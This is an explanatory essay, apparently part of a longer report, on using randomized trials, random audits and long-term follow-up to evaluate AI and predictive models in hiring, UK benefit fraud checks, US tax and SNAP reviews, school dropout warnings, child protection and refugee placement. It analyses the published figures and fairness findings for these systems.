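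The company also hid the algorithm's opinion from screeners in the ordinary half. In the other half, it told them that the algorithm had suggested an interview and asked whether they agreed. They agreed in 85% of cases, excluding applicants who had withdrawn, compared with 60% when they didn't know the algorithm's opinion. An employer that shows everyone the AI's advice will therefore see fewer disagreements, which are the cases that best show whose judgment is better.

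Cowgill also argues that the algorithm could improve on the humans because they had been inconsistent. Recruiters who usually rejected people from lesser-known colleges sometimes let one through, and those exceptions showed how such people performed. If an algorithm screens everyone consistently, this accidental exploration ends, and the next model will have less varied evidence to learn from unless the employer explores deliberately.

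### Trials of AI interviewers

Newer trials test AI that conducts interviews rather than screens résumés. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the largest, run with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company hiring customer service staff in the Philippines. The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. It randomly assigned about 60% of eligible applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent and 20% to one with a human recruiter, and let the remaining 20% choose. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardized test.

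| Share of all applicants assigned | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The relative increases are 12%, 18% and 17%. Of the PSG recruiters surveyed, 48% had predicted lower retention with the AI and only 13% had predicted higher. Retention rose because the AI interviews led to more hires, not because those hires were more likely to stay. Of the people who started work, 82% stayed a month in both groups.

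Recruiters knew which applicants the AI had interviewed and gave them higher interview scores. They may have been more generous when judging interviews they hadn't conducted. If so, this did no obvious harm, because the extra recruits didn't leave sooner. For every 10,000 applicants, human interviews led to about 80 fewer hires who stayed at least a month, so recruiters probably missed some suitable applicants. The AI covered more topics on average, 6.8 compared with 5.5, which may explain part of the gap.

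Staying in a job for a month is weak evidence of doing it well. In the 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the productivity of the people hired didn't decline. PSG supplied the data but had no part in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG.

Among the applicants who could choose, 78% picked the AI, and they had lower test scores than those who picked a human. If PSG had skipped the lottery, offered everyone the choice and compared the results, the AI would have started with weaker applicants and might have looked like the worse interviewer.

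The trial tested who should ask the questions, and humans still decided whom to hire, so it can't show how well an AI would choose recruits. It also doesn't show how many of the roughly 90% who got no offer would have been good employees, because PSG didn't hire any of them by lottery.

*Better Together* includes a trial of whether AI interviews help recruiters choose. Four technical jobs advertised on LinkedIn drew 4,323 applicants, of whom 1,108 completed an AI interview. For each of the 1,108, a lottery decided whether the recruiter drawing up the shortlist saw the AI's report. The hiring managers who then interviewed the shortlisted candidates saw only résumés and didn't know which group a candidate came from, so their judgments can be used to test whether the report improved the shortlists. The trial can't identify good applicants who were left off both shortlists or were among the three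 quarters who never completed the AI interview.

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026, *A Brave New World of Hiring*) ran a field experiment on interviews in which applicants submit answers online without meeting anyone. They report several cognitive biases in human recruiters' assessments that they didn't find in the AI's. This is a reason to doubt that AI ratings should be judged by how well they match human ones.

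Trials that follow applicants into the job are still rare. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, describes the outcome evidence from the Philippine trial as unusually direct. In Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?*, Jabarian says that PSG now uses randomized trials when it introduces its own AI, so the practice may be spreading, at least within that company.

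### What a hiring mistake costs

How much an employer loses from a false alarm depends on when it discovers the mistake. At the interview stage, it loses a few hours of staff time. Suppose an interview costs $500. At the yields estimated in *Hiring as Exploration*, the interviews for each hire would cost about $1,560 with the ordinary model, $1,850 with the exploring model and $5,000 with the recruiters' choices. Exploration adds about $290 per hire, which is small next to a professional salary.

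A false alarm costs far more when the applicant is hired than when the applicant is only interviewed. In the earlier example, an employer hires 45 rejected applicants by lottery and 18 do well, compared with 80% of its usual recruits. If each failed recruit costs $30,000 in wages, training and colleagues' time, the lottery produces 18 more failures than usual and costs an extra $540,000. Interviewing the same 45 people would cost $22,500, but it would show only whether they could pass an interview. An employer can start with interviews and keep the hiring lottery for jobs in which it has reason to doubt its interviews.

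When an employer misses a good applicant, it loses however much better that person would have been than whoever it hired instead. The loss may be close to nothing when many good people apply, although the rejected applicant still misses out on a job. It can be large when good people are scarce. The company in Cowgill's experiment made an offer to everyone who passed its interviews and still wanted more engineers, so each good applicant it overlooked could leave work undone.

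Exploratory hiring is most affordable where wages are low, outcomes come quickly and staff turnover is already high. The jobs in the Philippine trial paid about $280 to $435 a month. Hiring 500 rejected applicants by lottery for a month would cost at most about $220,000 in wages, plus training and any harm to customers, and any useful work they did would offset some of that. The employer could then estimate, to within about 4 percentage points, the share of rejected applicants who would last the month. Recruiters in the trial also took about twice as long to review AI interviews as human ones, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, so an employer comparing the two methods should count that time.

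## Random checks in welfare and tax credits

Random checks are easier to arrange in welfare than in hiring. An employer has to hire an applicant it would otherwise reject to see how well she works, but a benefit agency can find an incorrect claim it missed by asking the claimant for evidence. British and American authorities check claims at random every year, mostly to estimate how much money they pay out or collect wrongly. The same checks can test the AI that picks claims for staff to examine, provided someone compares its picks with the random sample and publishes the results.

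### Britain's advances model

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. The Department for Work and Pensions has used its fraud model on requests for repayable Universal Credit advances since May 2022, according to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor. If a request scores above a threshold, payment stops until a caseworker has reviewed the request.

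Caseworkers also receive a random sample of requests that the model rated low risk, and they don't see any scores. In its July 2025 fairness assessment, the Department for Work and Pensions gives two reasons for including these requests. Including them guards against confirmation bias, since caseworkers who saw only suspicious requests might start to suspect fraud in every request. It also lets the department monitor how much fraud the model misses.

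This design should produce a missed-case rate, but the assessment doesn't include one. Its main reported result from the sample is that the model is 2.9 times more effective than random selection at identifying fraudulent requests.

### What "2.9 times more effective" could mean

The department calculates this figure by dividing the share of high-risk requests that caseworkers refuse by the share they refuse in a comparison sample. That sample combines randomly selected low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions", which could mean two different things.

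Suppose first that half the comparison sample is high-risk and half is low-risk. Let *h* be the share of high-risk requests that caseworkers refuse and *l* the share of low-risk requests they refuse. The ratio is then

*h* / [(*h* + *l*)/2] = 2*h*/(*h* + *l*).

The ratio is largest when caseworkers refuse no low-risk requests, so that *l* is 0 and the ratio is 2. Except by chance, the department could not have got 2.9 this way.

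The other possibility is that the department samples both groups at the same rate, say one request in every hundred. The comparison sample then resembles all requests, most of which are presumably low-risk. If the model flags a share *q* of requests, the ratio is

*h* / [*qh* + (1 − *q*)*l*],

which can reach 2.9 as long as the model flags no more than about a third of requests. For example, it comes to 2.9 if the model flags 5% of requests and caseworkers refuse 20% of those and 6.2% of the rest.

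On this second reading, flagged requests are 2.9 times as likely as the average request to end in refusal, so a model that flags 5% of requests catches 2.9 × 5%, or about 15%, of the requests that caseworkers would refuse. The other 85% go through unless another control stops them. A model that flags 1% would catch only about 3%.

The Department for Work and Pensions doesn't disclose how many requests the model flags. The official record of the model omits the scale of its use under an exemption meant to protect crime prevention. But the department's most senior official gave the number of refusals in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to the committee of MPs that oversees public spending. Over three years, caseworkers refused about 7,000 requests that the model had rated high risk.

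That is roughly 2,300 a year, against 1.4 million advances paid in 2024/25, which averaged about £570 each. If caseworkers refused a tenth of flagged requests, the model flagged about 23,000 a year, caught about 5% of the requests they would have refused, and missed some 46,000, worth about £26 million. If they refused half of flagged requests, the missed cases would be worth £137 million. The department estimates that all fraud and error on advances comes to no more than £60 million a year, so either most flags are false alarms or the 2.9 figure means something else. These estimates are rough, partly because they use the number of advances paid instead of the number of requests scored.

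Schofield also told the committee that the department has no "formal random enquiry programme" to measure what proportion of advance requests are fraudulent. It infers the amount from its wider fraud statistics, which is why its estimate for 2024/25 ranges from £0 to £60 million. That absence is puzzling, because a random sample of low-risk requests sounds like the start of such a program. The sample may be too small to support a national estimate, or a caseworker's review may not be thorough enough to measure fraud.

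The department could settle the matter by stating how many low-risk requests caseworkers checked and how many they refused. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reported that the department planned to publish an "effectiveness assessment" of the model that year. DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) to the same committee, dated 10 July and published on 3 September, concerns that assessment. It is the obvious place to look for an explanation of the 2.9 figure.

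### Which claimants the model flags

The department also compared groups of claimants. For each group, it calculated how often the model flagged a request and how often a caseworker then refused it, and divided each rate by the same rate for a comparison group. A ratio of 1 means the two groups had the same rate.

| Group | Comparison group | Flagged | Refused once flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
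| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The startling figure for people aged 66 and over deserves little weight because it comes from only 0.1% of the requests, made by people who qualify in unusual ways. The figures for ages 55 to 65 are more worrying. Suppose the model flags 100 of every 10,000 requests from people aged 35 to 44, and caseworkers refuse 20 of those. Among 10,000 requests from people aged 55 to 65, it would flag 280, and caseworkers would refuse about 32. The model would delay 80 acceptable requests in the younger group and 248 in the older one.

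The delay is usually short. The median flagged request that a caseworker approved was paid one day after it was made, while unflagged requests were paid the same day. But a flagged claimant also has to find and send extra evidence, and a one-day delay can matter to someone who has asked for an advance to buy food.

The department accepts that the model works less well than it should for older claimants, and said it would retrain it. But the department's test for spotting such problems is weak. A group passes if its ratios for flagging and refusal are both above 1 or both below 1. Couples pass because the model flags them slightly less often than single people and caseworkers refuse their flagged requests far less often. Yet caseworkers have to review about four times as many requests from couples as from single claimants to find one they refuse. For people aged 55 to 65, they have to review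 1.7 times as many as for those aged 35 to 44. If a low refusal rate is a reason to suspect over-flagging, the case is stronger for couples than for older claimants.

The model flags non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, but caseworkers refuse flagged requests from the two groups at almost the same rate. A defender of the model could argue that a flag therefore means the same thing whatever the claimant's nationality, while a critic could reply that non-UK nationals are still checked more than twice as often. The National Audit Office describes non-UK nationals as over-referred.

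Neither side can settle the argument from the flagged requests alone. In the same made-up numbers, caseworkers would refuse 20 of 100 flagged requests from UK nationals and 44 of 227 from non-UK nationals. If the model missed another 20 fraudulent requests from UK nationals and another 44 from non-UK nationals, it would have caught half the fraud in each group. But if it missed 380 from UK nationals instead of 20, it would have caught only 5% of their fraud and still half of the other group's. The published ratios would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the department would have to split its random sample of low-risk requests by nationality and report the refusals in each part.

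IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) describes an inquiry into whether the model discriminates by nationality. The IMA, which monitors the rights of European citizens living in Britain, began the inquiry after hearing that the model might do so. It examined confidential material, concluded that nationality is not a risk factor in the model, and took no further action. That rules out one cause of the disparity, but a model can flag foreigners more often without using nationality if it uses other details that correlate with it. The inquiry's finding therefore doesn't show whether the extra flags are justified.

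The department counts a flag as correct if a caseworker refused to pay the advance, and describes those requests as confirmed to be fraudulent. But some honest claimants probably get refused because they can't produce the right document in time, which may be harder for someone whose papers are in another country or language. If so, the 0.97 for non-UK nationals makes the model's flags look better than they are. The department also feeds review outcomes back into the model, so mistaken refusals may affect later flags.

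Fraud also distorts the group figures. A fraudster may invent an age or nationality, so the characteristics on a fraudulent request may not be those of the person who sent it. The department rightly warns that a high ratio doesn't mean people in that group commit more fraud.

The department has no figures for most of the groups that British equality law protects. It asks claimants about race, religion, disability and other characteristics in an optional questionnaire, and analyzes the answers only when at least 70% of people give them. Too few flagged claimants answered, so age was the only protected characteristic it could examine. Amnesty International, as quoted by Trendall, told MPs that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". A larger random sample would not help unless the department also collected the protected characteristics of the people in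 it.

### What the checks save

The National Audit Office reports that the advances model saved an estimated £4.4 million over the three years to March 2025. The department couldn't tell auditors how much the model cost to build and run, because it doesn't separate that cost from its other spending on data analysis. We therefore don't know whether the model has saved more than it cost.

The savings figure includes fraud that caseworkers would have found without any model. If they had reviewed the same number of requests at random, they would have refused about 2,400 (7,000/2.9), assuming the 2.9 compares flagged requests with a typical mix of requests. The model would then account for about 4,600 of the refusals and £2.9 million of the savings over three years.

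Advances are a small part of the problem. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts overpayments of Universal Credit at £6.7 billion in 2025/26, or 8.5% of spending on the benefit. That estimate comes from the department's yearly checks of randomly sampled claims, which cover five or six benefits. For most of the others, the department carries forward earlier results. In 2025/26 the sampled benefits made up 91% of benefit spending.

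Besides this annual sample, the department runs a much larger program called Targeted Case Review, in which agents examine Universal Credit claims already in payment. The department selects most of these claims using data-based rules that flag signs of error. In 2024/25, agents found that 20% of the claims they reviewed were wrong, compared with 24% in the annual random sample. On the face of it, the department would have found more errors by selecting claims at random.

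The department told auditors that the two figures aren't really comparable, because the random sample counts any error of 10p or more, while the targeted reviews aim for large errors. This could explain the whole difference. Suppose that 24 of 100 random claims are wrong, 8 of them by more than £50 a month, while 20 of 100 targeted claims are wrong, 16 of them by more than £50 a month. Targeting would then find twice as many large errors, despite its lower overall error rate. The department could test this by applying one threshold to both groups and comparing the amounts of money involved.

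The UK's Department for Work and Pensions may already have what it needs for a fairer test of its selection rules. It picks some claims for Targeted Case Review at random, to check that no new types of error are spreading. If the same agents handle random and targeted claims in the same way, the difference between the two groups should show how much the rules add over random selection.

Random reviews would cost little compared with the program as a whole. From September 2024 to March 2025, a contractor carried out nearly 155,000 reviews for around £42 million, or about £270 each. At that price, making 1% of the 1.15 million reviews done by March 2025 random would have meant 11,500 random reviews costing about £3.1 million. All 1.15 million reviews saved an estimated £581 million, or about £505 each, so even if the random ones had saved nothing, the program would have lost about £5.8 million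 in savings. Some of these savings are forecasts of overpayments that would have continued without the reviews, so they are less certain than money already recovered.

The comparison will matter more if AI takes over the selection. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, November 2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose claims for review, with staff still making every decision. A year earlier, the department had one model in use and four in development, and told auditors that Denmark had around 100 for tackling fraud. A model that chooses full claims for review needs its own random comparison, because a good result on advances is weak evidence of how well the model would find hidden savings or undeclared partners.

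Parliament has had trouble getting such figures. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records that in October an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many referrals were upheld and how the rates differed between protected groups. The department replied that it doesn't use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates. The advances model sends requests to caseworkers for review, which the department evidently doesn't count as an investigation.

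The annual random sample also reveals errors that a fraud model isn't designed to find. In 2025/26 the department underpaid people by an estimated £1.2 billion through its own mistakes. Claimants missed out on another £3.7 billion because they hadn't reported something that would have raised their benefit. Together these sums equal about half of all overpayments. Agents in Targeted Case Review correct underpayments when they come across them, but the department judges the program mainly by the money it saves, so a selection rule that finds no underpaid claimants can still score highly.

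People can also disagree about what kind of error a random check has found. The National Audit Office objects that the department sometimes blames claimants for not declaring income from another benefit that the department itself pays. The department estimates that it overpaid £62 million in 2025/26 by failing to take such income into account. A model trained on the department's labels would flag careless claimants, when the remedy is for the department to check its own records.

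### When an audit program looks for the wrong thing

American researchers have used random audits to show how much a selection program's results depend on what it is designed to find. The IRS, the US tax authority, pays the Earned Income Tax Credit to low-income workers. The credit is the country's largest cash support program for people with low incomes. The IRS chooses which claimants to audit largely by automated means, and it doesn't record anyone's race.

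Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, nevertheless found that Black taxpayers were audited at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Among people claiming the tax credit, the range was 2.9 to 4.4 times. They studied about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mostly for the 2014 tax year, and estimated each taxpayer's race from their name and neighborhood. Because these estimates can be wrong, they calculated upper and lower limits for the gap and checked their assumptions on a subset of taxpayers who had stated their race in other government records.

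Among claimants who underreported similar amounts of tax, Black claimants were more likely to be audited, so differences in underreporting don't fully explain the gap in audit rates. The researchers measured underreporting using nearly 72,000 random IRS audits because, unlike ordinary audits, these include people the IRS had no reason to audit.

The researchers then used the random audits to simulate different ways of choosing which returns to audit. A taxpayer may claim too much credit, leave out income, or do both, whether by cheating or by mistake. Let *c* be the credit a person overclaimed and *u* the other tax the person failed to report. The main IRS program for auditing these claimants looks for *c*. The researchers compared choosing the returns with the highest predicted *c* with choosing those with the highest predicted *c* + *u*.

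The simulated program audited Black claimants at higher rates than others when it targeted only overclaimed credits, but at lower rates when it targeted all underreported tax. This is mostly because different claimants make different kinds of error. The largest amounts of underreporting came from people with business income who hid so much of it that they appeared poor enough for the credit. These people were disproportionately not Black. Black claimants' returns more often seemed to break the rules on who can claim a child, which affects the credit directly.

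Two programs can both predict perfectly and still rank taxpayers differently for audit, if one looks for overclaimed credits and the other for all missing tax. In a made-up example, Carl claims $3,000 in credit for a nephew who doesn't qualify. Dana, a contractor, hides most of her income, which saves her $6,000 in tax and gets her $1,500 of credit she shouldn't have. The first program ranks Carl first, with $3,000 against Dana's $1,500. The second ranks Dana first, with $7,500 against Carl's $3,000.

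An agency's usual counts of missed cases and false alarms would not reveal this failure. If an IRS manager checked whether audits of people like Carl found overclaimed credits, the program would appear to work. Dana's hidden income would not count as a miss, because the program was not designed to detect it. Random audits can reveal the problem because examiners look at the whole return, including the parts the selection program does not cover. A random check of the credit alone would also have missed the hidden income.

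The model's predictions also contributed to the problem. Black claimants overclaimed credits more often, but not by enough to justify the gap in audits. Elzayn and colleagues suspect that the available data, such as indirect evidence of which parent a child lives with, predict errors less well for some groups than for others. They found signs that the IRS could adjust its model to narrow the gap and still detect almost as much overclaimed credit. They are less sure of this than of their finding about the program's objective.

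The results also depend on simulated programs, because the IRS keeps the details of its own programs confidential. The researchers could see some of these details but could not publish them. Their main estimates are for 2014, although they found similar results for other years between 2010 and 2018. These results don't show how the IRS selects returns today.

Random audits can't determine which objective the IRS should choose. Congress might reasonably care more about people who claim a benefit they aren't entitled to than about people who underreport business income. If the IRS changed its objective but audited the same number of claimants, it would do fewer checks on children and more on business income and deductions. Each audit would cost more, but the audits would uncover more unpaid tax. Random audits let officials see this choice and measure its effects, when previously they might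 not have known they were making it.

Random checks also provide a more accurate record than ordinary audits do. The IRS conducts about 70% of its audits by mail. If the taxpayer doesn't reply in time, the IRS generally disallows the claim, and when the audit comes before the refund, the taxpayer usually loses the credit. Some of those taxpayers were presumably entitled to it but didn't understand the letter or couldn't gather the documents. An analyst who counted every disallowed claim as an error would repeat the British mistake of treating a refusal as proof of fraud.

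This thoroughness limits how many random audits the IRS can do, and they made up about 2% of audits for the 2014 tax year. A random audit is also a serious burden on an honest taxpayer, especially one waiting for a refund that the IRS freezes until the audit ends.

### Connecticut's trial of two selection rules

A trial in Connecticut compares an AI's choices with those of an older rule while both are in use. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) provides food benefits, which states administer under federal oversight. Connecticut reviews some households' benefits after approving them and corrects any errors, but it can't review everyone. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors through Predictive Modeling* (Lollo and Wallace, 2026) is a registered plan to test whether a predictive model picks better cases to review than the older rule does. The trial was due to begin on August 14, 2026,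 and to select cases until the end of December.

Each week the researchers randomly split the newly approved or renewed households into two equal groups. In one group, the state uses its existing rule for choosing cases to review, which prioritizes households receiving more than $400 in benefits, then those receiving $200 to $399, then the rest. Reviewers can also pick cases that look questionable. In the other group, two models score each household. One predicts whether its benefit is wrong, and the other predicts whether a review would fix the error. The state reviews the 60 households with the highest combined scores.

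Every chosen case then gets the same full review of income and expenses. By the end, the state should have reviewed about 1,250 cases from each half. Because a lottery divided the households, a large difference in the errors found should be due to the rules.

The main measure is the average dollar amount by which a review changes the benefit, up or down, so a household that gains $80 counts as much as one that loses $80. This avoids part of the problem with the IRS program, because the trial rewards a model for finding underpaid families as well as overpaid ones. The researchers will also count how many cases have any error and how many have one large enough to matter under federal rules ($58 or more in 2026).

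Lollo and Wallace expect to be able to detect a difference of $12 per case, or of 3.8 percentage points in the share of cases with an error. They describe these as improvements of 50% and 30%. This implies that they expect reviews under the existing rule to change benefits by about $24 on average and to find errors in about 13% of cases. The model therefore has to be much better than the existing rule for the trial to show an improvement reliably. If the model finds errors in 14% of cases instead of 13%, the trial probably won't detect the difference.

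The trial has no group of cases chosen for review at random, so the state can't use it to estimate how many errors either rule misses. Suppose the model finds errors in 17% of the cases it selects and the old rule in 13%. The state would have good reason to switch to the model, but it still wouldn't know how many of the unreviewed households have the wrong benefit. A rate of 3% would mean the model concentrates reviews where the errors are, while a rate of 12% would mean it does only slightly better than chance and most errors go uncorrected.

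A third group of 1,250 randomly chosen cases would answer this to within about 2 percentage points. It would also increase the number of reviews by half, and the extra reviews would probably find fewer errors each. Using 5 of the 60 weekly places for random cases would take less work, but would produce only about 100 random reviews over the trial. With so few, an observed error rate of 8% could plausibly reflect a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%.

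Connecticut may not need to pay for separate random checks, because states must already review a random sample of SNAP households regularly for the federal government. The government uses the results to estimate how often each state pays the wrong amount. The researchers trained their models partly on federal payment-error data, and the same kind of data could show which errors the models miss.

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 random households and find 100 with errors. The state could score all 1,000 with its model to see which ones the model would have selected. If the model selected 60 households, 12 of them with errors, it would have caught about 12% of the errors. The state could do the same for the part of its old rule based on benefit amounts. Reviewers' discretion would be harder to recreate, because no one recorded which of these households reviewers would have found questionable.

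The test would have to use households that weren't in the models' training data, or the models would look better than they are. It would also count some errors that a state review could not have fixed, such as income that a family hid successfully at the time. With only 100 errors in the sample, the true figure could easily be as low as 7% or as high as 20%, rather than 12%. Combining several years would narrow that range and take little more than an analyst's time, because the states have to do the reviews anyway.

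## Following decisions for years

To learn how a decision changed someone's life, an organization has to record the decision at the time, find out years later what happened to the person, and compare this with what happened to similar people it treated differently. A random check can establish within weeks that a benefit claim was wrong, but it can't show these longer-term effects.

### Building a follow-up study

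On the day of each decision, the organization saves the information the model received about the person, the model's version, its score or recommendation, whether staff saw that output, and what they decided. It also needs a record of what staff did afterwards, such as the tutoring a student received. The information has to be saved as it stood that day, because by 2029 a claimant's file may contain facts that nobody knew in 2026, and a model tested on the updated file would look more accurate than it was.

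An analyst then links each person to records that other bodies keep, such as payroll, benefit, court or hospital records. This is simple if both sets of records use the same identity number. Otherwise, a program compares names, birth dates and other details to estimate how likely two records are to belong to the same person.

A failed link between records is easy to mistake for an outcome. If the tax office spells a woman's surname differently, her records won't match and she will seem to have no job. Suppose half the people in each of two groups are working, but the link fails for 2% of one group and 12% of the other. The linked records will show employment rates of 49% and 44%, a gap caused entirely by failed links.

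Other people leave the data altogether, for instance by moving abroad. Suppose an agency follows 1,000 people and loses track of 100, and 450 of the remaining 900 have jobs. Employment is 50% among those it can still follow, but it could be from 45% to 55% in the original group. The analyst can give extra weight to remaining people who resemble those who left, but this corrects the figure only if the records contain the factors that made people leave.

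The study also needs a comparison group, ideally one chosen by lottery. A sharp cut-off provides a weaker one. Comparing people with those whose cases were decided before the model was introduced is riskier still, because the economy and the staff may have changed since. Whatever the method, the organization has to keep treating the two groups differently until the effect has had time to appear.

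### A school that helps the students its model flags

*On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* makes a simple point about schools.

The 2023 paper notes that predicting a student's results doesn't improve them unless someone acts on the prediction, for example by arranging tutoring. Once someone acts, the student's results no longer show whether the prediction was right.

Suppose a model flags 100 students as likely to drop out, and 40 of them would do so without help. The school tutors all 100, and 20 drop out. At another school, the model also flags 100 students, but 20 of them would drop out without help, and tutoring all 100 makes no difference. Both schools' records show 100 flagged students and 20 dropouts, even though tutoring prevented 20 dropouts at the first school and none at the second.

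An analyst who counts every flagged student who graduates as a false alarm will find 80 false alarms in each school. If the first school's tutoring had saved all 40 students, its model would seem to have been wrong every time. Each school also needs to know how flagged students fare without tutoring. If each offered tutoring to a random half of its flagged students, the first school would see the benefit, with a dropout rate of about 20% among those offered tutoring and 40% among the rest. The second school would see about 20% in both halves.

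### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. Each year the system used more than 40 facts about each middle-school student to estimate their chance of finishing high school on time, then labeled them low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) followed about 215,000 eighth-graders from four successive year groups until they were due to graduate.

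The system ranked students well. About 97% of those it labeled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and just under 70% of the high-risk group. But we can't tell from these figures whether the labels helped anyone.

To find out, Perdomo and colleagues used the cut-off between labels. After a small allowance for error, students with an estimated chance of graduating below about 75.5% got the high-risk label, and those just above it got the moderate one. A student at 75.4% is much like one at 75.6%, so a jump in graduation rates at that point should be due to the label. Among 1,888 students within one percentage point of the cut-off, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 5 percentage points, with a 95% range from −2 to 12, so the system may have helped a lot or not at all.

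The study began with 215,000 students, but this comparison used fewer than 1% of them. Detecting a 5-point effect reliably would take about four times as many students near the cut-off. Reaching that number would take about 16 years of student intakes, and the system lasted only 11 years. If the department had assigned the two labels by lottery among the same 1,888 students, the margin of error would have been about 3.5 points either way instead of 7. Halving the margin normally takes four times as many students, so this matches the fourfold gain in efficiency that Owen and Varian calculated for a full lottery.

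The department also didn't systematically record how schools responded to the scores, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. An average gain of 5 points could mean that every school helped a little, or that a few helped a lot and the rest did nothing. The two cases call for different remedies, but the data can't show which one occurred.

Follow-up did reveal a problem with the ranking. Among students whose actual graduation rate was 80%, the model predicted rates of about 35% for White students and about 60% for non-White students. A school working down the list would therefore have reached White students before non-White students who were equally likely to drop out. Help from schools could explain some of the difference between predicted and actual rates, but the modest effect at the cut-off suggests that most of it came from the model underestimating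 students' chances of graduating, especially those of White students.

Earlier trials of school warning systems were too short to show whether the systems affect graduation. Perdomo and colleagues describe one that randomly assigned 73 schools, with about 38,000 students, to use a warning system or not. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in the schools with a system, but there was no effect on the other outcomes measured, and most students were not yet close to graduating.

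### A child-protection score and hospital records

The Colorado trial, in which a lottery decided whether social workers saw a child's risk score, had a stronger comparison group. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills matched child-welfare files to hospital records by name, birth date and gender to measure what happened to the children. The estimated probability of a correct match was at least 95% for nearly all the children.

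The researchers obtained hospital records for the whole state, so a family that moved to another county stayed in the study. About 14% of the matched hospital visits took place outside the trial county. After they were reported, 57% of the children had no recorded visit. Most were probably healthy, but some may have left Colorado or had hospital records that weren't matched to them. The lottery should make such gaps about equally common in both groups, so they are more likely to make a real effect harder to detect than to create a false one.

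Grimon and Mills started counting visits 30 days after the lottery, because an investigation can itself lead to a child seeing a doctor for an old problem. Counting those early visits could have made a helpful investigation look harmful.

The hospital records ended in June 2022, three months after the trial, so the follow-up lasted between 3 and 20 months. A longer follow-up would have had limited value because the difference between the groups began to disappear when the trial ended and staff could see scores for every newly reported child, including those from the comparison group.

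The 21% fall in injury admissions was a drop of 0.03 per child from an average of 0.17. If the score had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. For the combined index of harm, the figure was just under 5%. These results are encouraging, but they come from a single county, and another trial could easily find a smaller effect.

The agency's own files would have given a different impression, because they showed no clear change in how often people reported the same children again. Repeat reports depend on who happens to see a child, as well as on how the child is treated. Reports from the police fell by about 12% and those from schools rose by about 8%, but chance could explain both changes.

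Keeping the linked data also lets researchers correct mistakes. Earlier versions of the paper reported strong statistical evidence that the score narrowed gaps in harm between groups of children. Grimon and Mills later found that a software command had produced the wrong result. The estimated reductions in these gaps are still large, at 50% to 80%, but they could be due to chance.

### Placing refugees in Switzerland

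Switzerland distributes refugees among its 26 cantons, or regions, roughly in proportion to population. The GeoMatch tool predicts what share of the next three years each refugee would spend employed in each canton, then recommends placements that raise total predicted employment within the quotas. Such tools have been piloted in four countries, but until recently every published estimate of their benefits came from simulations using past placements. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports the first randomized test.

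Between January 2020 and June 2023, a computer randomly gave each case (a person or a family) either GeoMatch's recommendation or a canton drawn at random under the same quotas. Placement officers saw both kinds of recommendation in the same format and followed 97% of them. Neither they nor the refugees knew which method had produced the recommendation. Each group also had the same number of places in each canton, so GeoMatch couldn't succeed just by sending more people to the cantons with the most jobs.

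| Outcome | Comparison group | Gain with GeoMatch (percentage points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first three years employed, all 2,000 cases | 22.3% | 2.2 | 0.05 to 4.3 |
| Share of first three years employed, cases placed in 2022–2023 | 22.3% | 3.9 | 1.1 to 6.7 |
| Any adult employed after three years, all cases | 47.7% | 5.2 | 1.1 to 9.2 |

Employment was almost the same in the two groups throughout the first year, and the gap then widened until the end of the study. Researchers running a one-year trial would probably have concluded that the tool didn't work.

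The researchers used government employment records, and by the end they had lost track of only 2.5% of adults in the comparison group and 2.3% in the GeoMatch group. These losses could in theory cancel the 2.2-point gain, but only if nearly all the missing adults in the comparison group had worked throughout the three years and nearly all those in the GeoMatch group had not worked at all. That is very unlikely, and a statistical correction for the missing adults barely changed the result.

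GeoMatch had no detectable effect on people placed in 2020 and 2021. Bansak and colleagues attribute this to the pandemic, because the models were trained on data from an earlier labor market. They had warned of this risk before seeing results, but they hadn't planned to compare these particular years. The explanation is plausible, although the trial can't rule out others.

The gain was about 0.7 extra months of work per adult. Each extra month was worth an estimated 1,950 Swiss francs to the government in lower benefits and higher tax revenue, so the gain was worth about 1,365 francs, compared with an assumed running cost of 50 francs, excluding development. The benefit would be smaller if some refugees whom GeoMatch placed took jobs that refugees in the comparison group would otherwise have got. Separate quotas prevent competition for places in a canton, but not for jobs there. This effect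 was probably small, because there were only 2,000 cases, spread over the country and several years.

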